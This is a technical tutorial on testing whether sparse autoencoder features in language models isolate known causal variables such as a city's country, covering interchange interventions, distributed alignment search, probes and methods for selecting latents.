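# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features isolate known causal variables

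## What it means for a feature to isolate a causal variable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and rewrites the activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. One way to check is to pick a concept that the language model already uses and see whether a handful of directions carry that concept and nothing else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, that SAE directions did no better at this than the raw entries of the language model's activity.

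Suppose a language model correctly completes prompts about cities, and a researcher believes that certain internal features represent the city's country. To test this, the researcher records the values of those features on a prompt about Tokyo, then runs the model on prompts about Paris and overwrites the same features with the Tokyo values. The features isolate the country if the model now outputs "Japan" when asked which country Paris is in, but still outputs "French" when asked what people in Paris speak. Getting both answers from the same features is difficult. Replacing everything the model has computed about Paris would also produce "Japan", but it would change the language to Japanese as well. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset of questions like these about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

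### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each entry in the vector is a neuron. In Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, an activation has 4,096 neurons. A feature is any part of an activation that a researcher treats as a unit. It can be a neuron, a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions.

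Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, so they are a poor choice of what to copy from Tokyo to Paris. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and copying its value copies some of everything it helps represent.

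The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Using these directions causes interference, since an active feature slightly affects the values read for others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this tradeoff in small networks trained on synthetic data, for instance with five features and two dimensions. It found that networks store the additional features when those features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features are rarely active together.

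Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes perhaps the simplest such case, in which the features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, so rotating the coordinates would separate them.

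### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to find the feature directions from activations alone. Write $h$ for an activation with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into a longer vector $f$ with $m$ entries, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no entry of $f$ falls below zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, which is the SAE's unit. A latent has a direction (a column of $W_d$) and a rule for when and how strongly it is active (the matching row of $W_e$, with its bias). Huang and colleagues gave their SAE 16,384 latents for the 4,096 neurons. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

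$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h}\Big(\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1\Big)$$

over $N$ activations, typically from a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths of the active latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. What one would really like to keep small is the number of latents active on an activation, whose average goes by the name L0. But as Barez and colleagues explain, a count has zero slope almost everywhere, which leaves gradient-based training nothing to follow. Decoder directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ strongest latents.

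Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in an SAE's training objective measures whether its features match concepts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) calls this objective "only a substitute for the true goal", which is to find meaningful features. Researchers cannot score an SAE directly against the true features, because they train it to find those features. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that it has found them, since the neurons themselves, or any rotation of them, reconstruct an activation perfectly whether or not their directions are meaningful. Sparsity rules out some sets of directions, but different sparse dictionaries can still reconstruct equally well.

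Bad reconstruction, however, is a problem. If $\hat h$ differs from $h$, an experiment on the latents is partly an experiment on a vector that the network never computed. Huang and colleagues point out that the larger this error, the less faithful the SAE is to the model it is meant to explain.

### Causal variables and interchange interventions

We need a description of what the country does before we can say that a feature "is" the country. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. A small causal model is enough for the city prompts. Its inputs are *City* and *Question*. *Country* and *Language* are each looked up from *City*. *Answer* equals *Country* if the question asks for the country, and *Language* if it asks for the language. *Country* is a causal variable,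 which means that it is a quantity in this high-level description and that changing it should change the output in a way we can predict beforehand.

An intervention overrides a mechanism and fixes the variable at a chosen value. In an interchange intervention the chosen value comes from a second input. Call the input that the model is processing the base, $b$, and the input that supplies the value the source, $s$. On the causal model $\mathcal{H}$, the interchange intervention on a variable $X$ gives the output

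$$y = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow \mathrm{get}(\mathcal{H},\, s,\, X)}(b)$$

where "get" returns the value that $X$ takes when $\mathcal{H}$ runs on $s$. On the network $\mathcal{M}$, with a feature $F$ that supposedly plays the part of $X$, the matching operation is

$$\hat y = \mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow \mathrm{get}(\mathcal{M},\, s,\, F)}(b)$$

If $F$ implements $X$, then $\hat y$ should equal $y$. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of base and source pairs for which this holds.

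Mueller and colleagues use addition as an example. The base is 17 + 25, where adding the ones digits carries a one, and the source is 30 + 47, where it does not. Setting the carry variable in the base to its source value changes the causal model's output from 42 to 32. If copying two features of the network's activation from the source run to the base run also changes the network's output from 42 to 32, that is evidence that those features represent the carry. The wrong answer is informative because a network that was still adding correctly would output 42.

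Researchers could instead set a feature to zero or add noise to it, but copying its value from a real input ensures that the feature only takes values it would actually take. Geiger and colleagues point out that interchange interventions differ more sharply from steering, in which researchers push an activation in some direction to change what the model does. If part of an activation has the same value on every input, it holds no information about the input. Pushing it might still change the output, but an interchange intervention on it has no effect.

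If the feature is not a set of neurons, the swap requires a change of coordinates. We map the base and source activations into the new coordinates, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and map the result back. With a rotation, this loses no information from the other coordinates, because rotating back recovers them exactly. With an SAE, the encoder and decoder serve as the two maps, and the result lacks whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

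### Four claims that are easy to run together

"This feature represents the country" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one may be worthless for the next.

Saying that a feature isolates the country variable can mean that the feature correlates with the country, so that someone could guess the country from the feature's value better than chance. Many descriptions of SAE latents rest on this kind of correlation, since they come from looking at the inputs on which a latent is most active. But the network may not use a feature that correlates with the country. Geiger and colleagues stress that being able to read a concept from an activation does not guarantee that the activation plays a causal role in behaviour.

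A stronger claim is that the feature changes the country, so that swapping the feature changes the answer from France to Japan. Establishing this requires an intervention, but the test is easy to pass because swapping the entire activation may also change the answer.

The claim in the Paris question is that the feature changes only the country. Evidence for this has to come from prompts about other attributes, where intervening on the feature should leave the model's answers unchanged. Such evidence covers only the attributes tested, so a feature that doesn't affect answers about the language might still affect answers about the city's latitude.

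Finally, isolating the variable might mean that the feature carries all of the country information, so that the network could not recover the country from anything else. Swapping does not establish this, because it can change the answer even when part of the old value remains elsewhere in the activation, or at another token or layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Successful steering does not show that this direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. In their survey, they recommend removing a feature and checking whether the concept disappears from the model's responses. If the concept remains, they take this as a sign of redundant features.

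### A worked example in two dimensions

An example with two neurons is enough to distinguish most of these claims. Let the country variable be +1 for France and −1 for Japan, and let the language variable be +1 for French and −1 for Japanese. The network stores the country along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the language along (−0.6, 0.8). The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Later layers read each variable from the sign of the activation's coordinate along that variable's direction.

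A base with both variables at +1 has the activation (0.8, 0.6) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 1.4). A source with both at −1 has (−0.2, −1.4). To swap the coordinate along the country direction, one notes that it is +1 in the base and −1 in the source, and so subtracts 2 × (0.8, 0.6) from the base. These are the possible swaps:

| Swapped part | New activation | Country coordinate | Language coordinate | Result |
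|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (−0.2, 1.4) | 0.68 | 1.24 | neither flips |
| Neuron 2 | (0.2, −1.4) | −0.68 | −1.24 | both flip |
| Both neurons | (−0.2, −1.4) | −1 | −1 | both flip |
| Coordinate along (0.8, 0.6) | (−1.4, 0.2) | −1 | 1 | country alone flips |

No choice of neurons isolates either variable in this pair, but the right direction isolates it exactly. Both neurons are polysemantic only because the variables' directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. There is no superposition, since two dimensions are enough to represent two variables.

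If all four combinations of country and language are equally common, neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with the country and neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.6. Someone choosing by correlation would pick neuron 1, even though swapping its value doesn't change the country.

The result also depends on the choice of pair. If the source has the other country but the same language, its activation is (−1.4, 0.2). Swapping neuron 1 now produces (−1.4, 1.4), with a country coordinate of −0.28 and a language coordinate of 1.96. The country flips while the language stays the same, so neuron 1 looks like a clean country feature. A test made only of such pairs would pass it, which illustrates Mueller and colleagues' warning that careless sampling of source inputs can leave out the crucial settings.

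The example also shows how the SAE's loss can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose one SAE has four latents, pointing along plus and minus the country direction and plus and minus the language direction. Each of the four possible activations switches on two latents at strength 1. Reconstruction is perfect, and the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. A second SAE has one latent pointing at each of the four activations. Only one latent is active each time, at strength √2, or about 1.41, and reconstruction is again perfect, so the second SAE has the lower loss. Yet each of its latents represents a combination, such as French-speaking France, and none represents the country alone. With the original base and source, no selection of its latents flips only the country. Swapping both the latent active on the base and the latent active on the source turns the base into the source, and swapping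 just one of them gives the zero vector. This case is extreme, because a real dictionary has too few latents to represent every combination of every attribute, but the loss does not rule out milder versions.

The fourth claim needs one more change to the example. Suppose an SAE has two duplicate latents along the country direction, active at strengths 0.7 and 0.3 on the base and inactive on the source. Two more latents point the opposite way, active at 0.7 and 0.3 on the source and inactive on the base. Suppose also that the country feature consists of the stronger latent from each pair. Setting these two latents to their source values turns the first off and its opposite on, which moves the country coordinate from 1 to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The answer flips and the language is unchanged, so this feature changes only the country. But it does not carry all of the country information, because the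 two weaker latents carry the rest.

### The contenders, and what to compare them with

The tests compare several kinds of feature. Neurons are the activation's own coordinates and require no learning. SAE latents come from a dictionary learned without reference to the variable, so a researcher has to pick out the relevant ones. A linear probe is a classifier trained with labels to predict the variable from the activation, and the directions it relies on can serve as a feature. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses gradient descent to learn the subspace whose interchange best produces the outputs that the causal model predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a change of coordinates with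 one subspace for each variable and another for causally irrelevant information. In the two-neuron example, successful DAS training for the country would find the line along (0.8, 0.6).

A score for SAE latents means little without a baseline and a skyline to compare it with. The baseline is a simple method that a new technique ought to beat, usually neurons in this case. If latents separate country from language no better than neurons do, the SAE has not helped with this variable. The skyline is a supervised result, usually from DAS, that shows how high a score is achievable. DAS has an advantage over the SAE because it is trained on the variable being tested, whereas the SAE is a general-purpose tool.

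The skyline helps show whether a low score reflects the network or the dictionary. Huang and colleagues point out that a network may not represent two attributes separately, in which case no method could find a feature that changes one without changing the other. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, examined this question for a city's country and continent. Their score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other stays the same. Neurons reached about 70% and DAS about 95% in the first seven layers. The 95% means that GPT-2 Small has nearly separate linear subspaces for country and continent. An SAE whose latents spanned them could have scored as high as DAS, about 25 points above the neurons.

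## Choosing the variables and building a supervised reference

Some variables have a less useful skyline than country and continent do in GPT-2 Small. Huang and colleagues tested the year in which a Nobel laureate was born, using activations from layer 7 of Llama2-7B. Swapping the SAE latents selected for birth year changed the answer to the other laureate's year only 1% of the time, but their best supervised method did so only 12.3% of the time. Averaging the 12.3% with how often the other attributes stayed the same gives about 48%, roughly the score of a swap that changes nothing. Nobody had shown that this layer had a separate birth-year feature, so the 1% is not evidence for or against SAEs.

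### What the variable must satisfy

The network has to perform the task. Huang and colleagues kept the 800 of their 3,552 cities and the 90 of their 150 prompt templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate, and the model answered 97.1% of the resulting prompts correctly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses only inputs that the model gets right, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as failures of interpretation.

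The variable also has to affect the output, and its value has to differ between the base and the source. Copying the language from Lyon to Paris should leave the answer as "French", which is also the answer when nothing is copied.

The variable must vary separately from the others. A city's country determines its continent and usually predicts its language. To tell a country feature from a language feature, a researcher needs pairs such as Madrid and Mexico City, which share a language but not a country. If country and language always changed together, no experiment on those inputs could separate them.

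Even with suitable data, Huang and colleagues could not cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, with any of five supervised methods. Since the methods had different training objectives, the entanglement is probably in Llama2-7B itself. But all five can only find sets of neurons or linear subspaces, so they would have missed a non-linear separation.

Finally, some supervised method has to isolate the variable at the layer and token where the SAE operates. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show how much success depends on that location. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". The variable is whether the repeated name came first or second. Wu and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction for it in the residual stream, which is the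 running sum of all layers' outputs at a token. At the last token, swapping this direction produced the predicted answer about 11% of the time just before layer 8 and about 70% just after it. At earlier tokens, it almost never did. An SAE trained one layer too early would therefore do poorly on this variable, as would any other method.

### Reading a variable with a probe

The simplest supervised method is a linear probe. It multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix of weights $\theta$ to get one score for each possible value of the attribute, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct value. The probe needs only the attribute's values as labels. The feature to swap is the subspace that the directions in $\theta$ span.

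High probe accuracy can be almost meaningless. In Huang and colleagues' data, a linear probe predicted birth years with 100% accuracy when newly worded prompts were about laureates it had trained on, but with only 1% accuracy for new laureates. With 4,096 neurons and only 600 laureates, a linear classifier can memorise each person's birth year.

A probe can also generalise perfectly and still read a direction that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. A probe can read $x$ from $h_1$ without error, but $h_1$ has no connection to the output, so swapping its value doesn't change the output. Probe training doesn't use the network's output, so it doesn't favour $h_3$ over $h_1$.

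The relaxed linear adversarial probe looks for the subspace whose removal defeats a classifier. Let $W$ be a matrix whose $k$ rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Then $W^\top W h$ is the part of $h$ inside the subspace they span, and subtracting it leaves the rest. Training sets two players against each other:

$$\min_\theta \max_W \sum_h \mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^\top (I - W^\top W)h,\; A_h\big)$$

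Here CE is the cross-entropy and $A_h$ is the correct value of the attribute. The classifier $\theta$ learns to recover the attribute from what remains, while $W$ learns to remove whatever information the classifier uses. Training uses the same labels as an ordinary probe.

The adversarial probe finds linearly readable information more thoroughly, but it still doesn't test whether the network uses that information. Correlated attributes are another problem. If the language helps predict the country, $W$ has to remove the language too before the classifier fails, so swapping the resulting subspace may change both. For the birth year, swapping the adversarial probe's subspace changed the answer 0.8% of the time.

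### Training on the intervention itself

DAS puts the intervention inside the training loop:

1. Perform an interchange intervention in coordinates rotated by an orthogonal matrix, replacing the first $k$ coordinates of the base activation $h_b$ with those of the source activation $h_s$.
2. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and the answer that the causal model predicts.
3. Adjust the rotation to lower it, keeping the network's own weights fixed.

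Only the $k$ swapped directions matter, so Huang and colleagues learned just those, as the rows of a matrix $W$. The new activation is

$$\tilde h = h_b + W^\top W (h_s - h_b)$$

and the loss for an attribute $A$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{M}_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(b),\; A_s\big)$$

where $A_s$ is the source's value. For a prompt asking for the country of Paris, with Tokyo as the source, the label is "Japan". This is a counterfactual label: the correct answer to a question about what would happen after the swap.

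The researcher has to choose $k$. Huang and colleagues tried values from 32 to 2,048, and 512 or 2,048 worked best for most attributes. The skyline may therefore swap up to half of the activation's dimensions, which matters when comparing it with a handful of latents.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}}$ does not penalise a subspace for also carrying information about other variables. In Llama2-7B, intervening on the subspace that DAS learned for the continent also changed the timezone 62% of the time.

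Multi-task DAS adds a loss for leaving the other attributes alone. On a prompt about another attribute $A^*$, the network should still give the base's value after the swap:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}} + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{M}_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(b^*),\; A^*_b\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes and $b^*$ is a prompt asking for $A^*$.

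| Method | Labels it needs | What its training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The attribute's value for each input | Predicting the value from the activation |
| Adversarial probe | The attribute's value for each input | Removing what a linear classifier needs |
| DAS | The answer expected after each swap | Changing the target attribute |
| Multi-task DAS | The answers expected after each swap, on prompts about every attribute | Changing the target and preserving the rest |

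The extra loss is what makes multi-task DAS the natural skyline for a test of isolation. It can also buy isolation by giving up on the target. For a city's language, on prompts with new wording, the multi-task version left other attributes unchanged far more often than DAS did, but it changed the language only 20% of the time, against 54%. A researcher should therefore look at both numbers before treating the average as a level that an SAE ought to reach. (A cheaper reference, a supervised dictionary, averages the activations that share a label and needs no gradient descent.)

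### Automating the choice of token

DAS requires a site, and researchers usually pick the last token of the entity's name out of habit. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang et al., 2025) instead trains a second network to choose the tokens within a given layer. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city", along with the target model's activations on the base and source prompts. It pairs source tokens with base tokens and constructs the subspace to swap between them. On Llama-3-8B, HyperDAS scored higher than multi-task DAS on every type of entity.

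Giving the search this much freedom allows solutions that score well without locating the target attribute. The second network could get a perfect score by learning to swap something effective only when the prompt asks about that attribute, and otherwise doing nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore hide the part of the base prompt that reveals which attribute it asks about. They also add a loss that encourages one-to-one pairing of tokens, because the method can otherwise spread one source token across most of the base prompt. Such solutions scored about 94% with the soft pairings used in training, but failed once each token had to have a single partner.

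The best-scoring version still behaves oddly on three-token city names. It usually reads the attribute from the last token of the source's name and writes it to the second-last token of the base's. If the country is stored at one token position, reading and writing should both use that position. Sun and colleagues built a symmetric version that enforces this. It did slightly better on cities and much worse on verbs, and its overall average was barely above that of multi-task DAS.

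HyperDAS is useful for finding where a variable might be. Using it as a skyline for an SAE is fair only if the SAE's latents go through the same swaps at the same tokens.

### Can an optimised subspace succeed for the wrong reason?

DAS keeps whatever subspace produces the right answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that a subspace can do this without being where the network stores the variable. For a swap along a direction to work, the base and source must have different coordinates along it, and later layers must respond when the coordinate changes. A genuine feature has both properties. But an optimiser can also combine a direction that has only the first with a direction that has only the second:

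$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected direction varies with the input but cannot affect the output. Activations barely vary along the dormant direction, though a change along it could affect the output. Swapping activations along the sum of the two directions turns variation in the disconnected direction into a change along the dormant one.

The three-unit network has both a disconnected unit, $h_1$, and a dormant one, $h_2$, which is 0 on every real input but has a weight of 2 in the output. Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, with hidden activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the coordinate along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ adds 2 to each of the first two units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if $h_3$ had been swapped. But the swap has moved the activation off the line through the origin and (1, 0,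 1), where the activations for all real inputs lie.

To find this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues went back to the sentences about Mary and John. They trained DAS inside an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. This kind of layer expands the activation into a longer hidden vector, here with 3,072 entries, and then projects it down to 768. At least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions therefore cannot affect anything. Earlier work had found that this particular MLP layer contributes little to the task. They measured by what percentage each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where a value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

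| What they swapped | MLP hidden vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect vanished along with the part that has no path to the output, and swapping the entire vector slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream all three swaps worked. (No direction there is disconnected from everything, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the attention heads responsible for copying the name cannot read.)

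They expect the MLP result to be common, arising wherever an MLP layer lies between two parts of the network that communicate through the residual stream. The layer's hidden vector will contain some direction that tracks the message and some direction that could imitate the message's effect. They could find such a direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights discard, so even a faithful feature will usually have a disconnected part. To show that a genuine feature can fail the test, they applied it to $h_3$ in the three-unit network. The connected part of $h_3$ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that swapping along this vector yields 1.8 instead of 5.

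However, that calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, and swapping a coordinate requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so $h_3$ passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both candidates have some component along it. So we can't use the toy network to tell whether the test works, but the broader point about disconnected parts doesn't depend on this example.

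Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. A model's preference for one answer can shrink by half without any answer changing. Makelov and colleagues respond that networks often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this much influence would together change the answer.

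In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only mean "return the source's answer". This seems right, and Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), who include the DAS developer Atticus Geiger, acknowledge in a later version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, that the effect appears strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. This objection doesn't account for the result on names, where the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from those used in training.

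The disagreement matters less for building a skyline, because both groups found a direction in the residual stream that changes the answer 70 to 75% of the time, and both accept it as genuine. The residual stream is safer because every update to a token passes through it, so no information can bypass the swap at that token. This protection is weaker at a city's name, since later tokens may already have copied the country at an earlier layer. Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction separately, from what the name-copying heads respond to, and its cosine similarity with their original direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

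A skyline that relied on a dormant direction would be unfair to SAEs in particular. A direction that barely varies contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so an SAE could reconstruct activations well without learning it.

### Why the maps are linear

DAS can only rotate the activation, so it may miss variables that do not lie in linear subspaces. A more flexible map might capture them and give a better skyline, but if the map were unrestricted, even a perfect score would carry no information about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm.

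Suppose a map splits each activation into a country coordinate and everything else. Replacing the country coordinate for Paris with the one for Tokyo creates a combination that no real prompt produces. An unrestricted map can send that combination back to whichever activation makes the network output the required answer, so the swap can succeed even if the network has no country variable.

A rotation lacks this freedom because it treats every activation in the same way, so what it does to the Paris–Tokyo swap constrains what it does to all the others. This is why success with linear DAS on new cities is informative. But this conclusion assumes that networks store variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow without that assumption. HyperDAS already allows slightly more complexity than linear DAS. Each of its swaps is linear, but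 the subspace can differ from one prompt to the next.

The reverse inference is weaker. If DAS fails, the variable may be absent, or the network may store it non-linearly or at another site. None of these would be a flaw in the SAE, since its decoder also adds up fixed directions.

### Whether the attributes are the network's own

All these methods start from a variable a person chose. The network may use different variables, in which case an SAE could find them and still fail the test.

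Li and colleagues give an example in which the right variable is known. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute ($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$, where each $o$ is true or false. Using DAS, they found a site where swapping seemed to transfer the final answer 78% of the time. The site in fact appeared to carry only $o_3$, which equals the final answer whenever $o_1$ and $o_2$ are not both true. A researcher who chose "the final answer" as the variable would have tested an SAE at this site against the wrong variable.

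A city's language may be a natural case of the same problem. Li and colleagues trained multi-task DAS to isolate this variable in Llama-3.1-8B and reached only 14.3% accuracy on held-out data. Swaps worked about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but mostly failed between languages. Since a swap between two cities that share a language should change nothing, the 98% is weak evidence that the subspace carries language. Perhaps Llama has no general variable for a city's language that is separate from its country.

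A successful intervention partly answers the objection, because the network's response doesn't come from the person who chose the label. If swapping a subspace changes the model's answer from France to Japan for cities not used in training, and leaves its other answers unchanged, then later layers use that subspace as the country. The post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a related point about SAEs, that it is hard to know whether a learned dictionary matches the model's own features without looking at what the model does with its activations downstream.

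The answer is only partial because the network might represent the country using smaller units. A test can allow for this by letting several latents stand for one variable. An SAE with separate latents for northern and southern France would then not be penalized, as long as swapping them together changes the country. It would score lower if its latents mixed the country with something else, such as the language, that the skyline had shown to be separable.

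## Selecting the dictionary features that stand for a variable

An SAE's latents come without labels, so every test of an SAE needs a step to select the latents that stand for the variable. A poor selection can make a good dictionary fail the test.

In the earlier example with duplicate country latents, swapping only the stronger latent of each pair was enough to flip the answer. Suppose instead that each pair were a trio, with strengths 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Swapping all six latents in this dictionary still moves the country coordinate from 1 to −1, but swapping only the strongest of each trio in the same dictionary moves it to 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the answer stays "France".

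### Choosing latents by correlation

Huang and colleagues selected latents with a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the latent strengths $f$:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \sum_h \ell\big(\Theta f(h),\, A_h\big) + \frac{1}{C}\lVert \Theta \rVert_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\Theta$ holds the weights. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. The selected feature consists of the latents whose weight exceeds a small threshold $\varepsilon$. Raising $C$ weakens the penalty, so more latents are selected. The best value of $C$ varied by attribute.

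This penalty discourages selecting duplicate latents. To add 1 to the classifier's score, a latent active at 0.4 needs a weight of 2.5, while a latent active at 0.3 needs 3.3. The penalty is therefore smallest when the classifier puts all the weight on the strongest latent and drops the other two, which is the selection that failed above. A classifier needs only enough latents to make the prediction, but a swap may need every latent that carries the variable. Like the adversarial probe, the classifier may also rely on the language.

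A simpler rule compares averages. Let $P$ be a set of inputs with some property, such as being about a French city, and $N$ a set without it. The score of latent $j$ is

$$d_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f_j(x)$$

and the researcher keeps the $k$ latents with the largest scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, use this rule to find latents for concepts such as a person's profession, with $k$ set to 1, 2 or 5. They chose it because earlier work on neurons had found it about as good as more complicated methods.

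Ranking latents by mean difference doesn't penalise duplicates, but it favours latents with large activations. A latent with an activation of 2 on French cities and 0 on all others scores 2, while one with 10 on French cities and 7 on all others scores 3 and ranks higher, although it is a much worse indicator of France. The rule also handles only one value of the variable at a time. Changing France to Japan requires turning French latents off and Japanese ones on, so a country feature has to combine the latents selected for every country. Huang and colleagues' full dataset has 158 countries, so this feature could contain up to 158 latents even with $k = 1$.

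For two other tests in the suite, the benchmark's developers rank latents by how much each contributes to the output of a linear probe. In the blog post that first announced the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that this gives scores that correlate strongly with those from latents chosen by a language-model judge. The choice of rule may therefore matter less in some tests than in others. (Researchers have also ranked latents by F1 score, edited them greedily, or used a DAS solution as a guide.)

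All of these rules are correlational, so they can select latents that the network does not use. This affected the original comparison on Llama2-7B, in which Huang and colleagues chose latents with a classifier but chose neurons by training directly on interventions. Their result for latents against neurons therefore partly reflects the difference between the two selection methods.

### Training a mask on the intervention

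Differential binary masking selects latents by the effect of swapping them. Trying every subset is impossible, since 16,384 latents have $2^{16384}$ subsets, and an on/off choice has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The method therefore lets each latent be partly swapped during training. Each latent $j$ gets a trainable number $m_j$, and the new latent strengths are

$$f = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \odot f_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T) \odot f_{\text{source}}$$

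The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $T$ is a temperature. The decoder turns $f$ into an activation, and the language model continues its forward pass from there. The loss compares the model's output with the counterfactual label. Training changes only $m$, leaving the SAE and the language model fixed.

Lowering $T$ during training pushes each mask value $\sigma(m_j/T)$ towards 0 or 1. If $m_j = 0.5$, the mask value is 0.51 at a temperature of 10, so the latent takes about half its value from each input. At a temperature of 0.1, the mask value is 0.993 and the swap is nearly complete. Chaudhary and Geiger lowered $T$ from 10 to 0.1 over 20 passes through the training data. Karvonen and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.0001 over two passes.

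Training can leave some features partly swapped. At a temperature of 0.1, an entry with $m_j = 0.05$ still gives a 62% swap, which sets the latent to a value that it may have on neither input. The usual sparsity penalty can make this worse. When Huang and colleagues trained masks over neurons, they added $\lambda\lVert m \rVert_1$ to the loss, with $\lambda$ around 0.001. Because the penalty applies to $m$ and not to $\sigma(m/T)$, it pulls entries towards $m_j = 0$, where the feature is half swapped rather than off. Their final threshold includes a neuron only if $1 - \sigma(m_j/T)$ is below a small $\varepsilon$, which excludes anything half swapped.

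Without a threshold, some mask entries can stay fractional, as happened in the tutorial *IOI with Masked Interventions* (Wu, 2024). Wu trained a mask over the 768 neurons of GPT-2 Small's residual stream at layer 8, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The temperature fell to 0.0000001, but the mask entries still summed to 534.7, which isn't a whole number. Wu's penalty coefficient of 1, far above the value that worked best for Huang and colleagues, may have held the fractional entries near zero.

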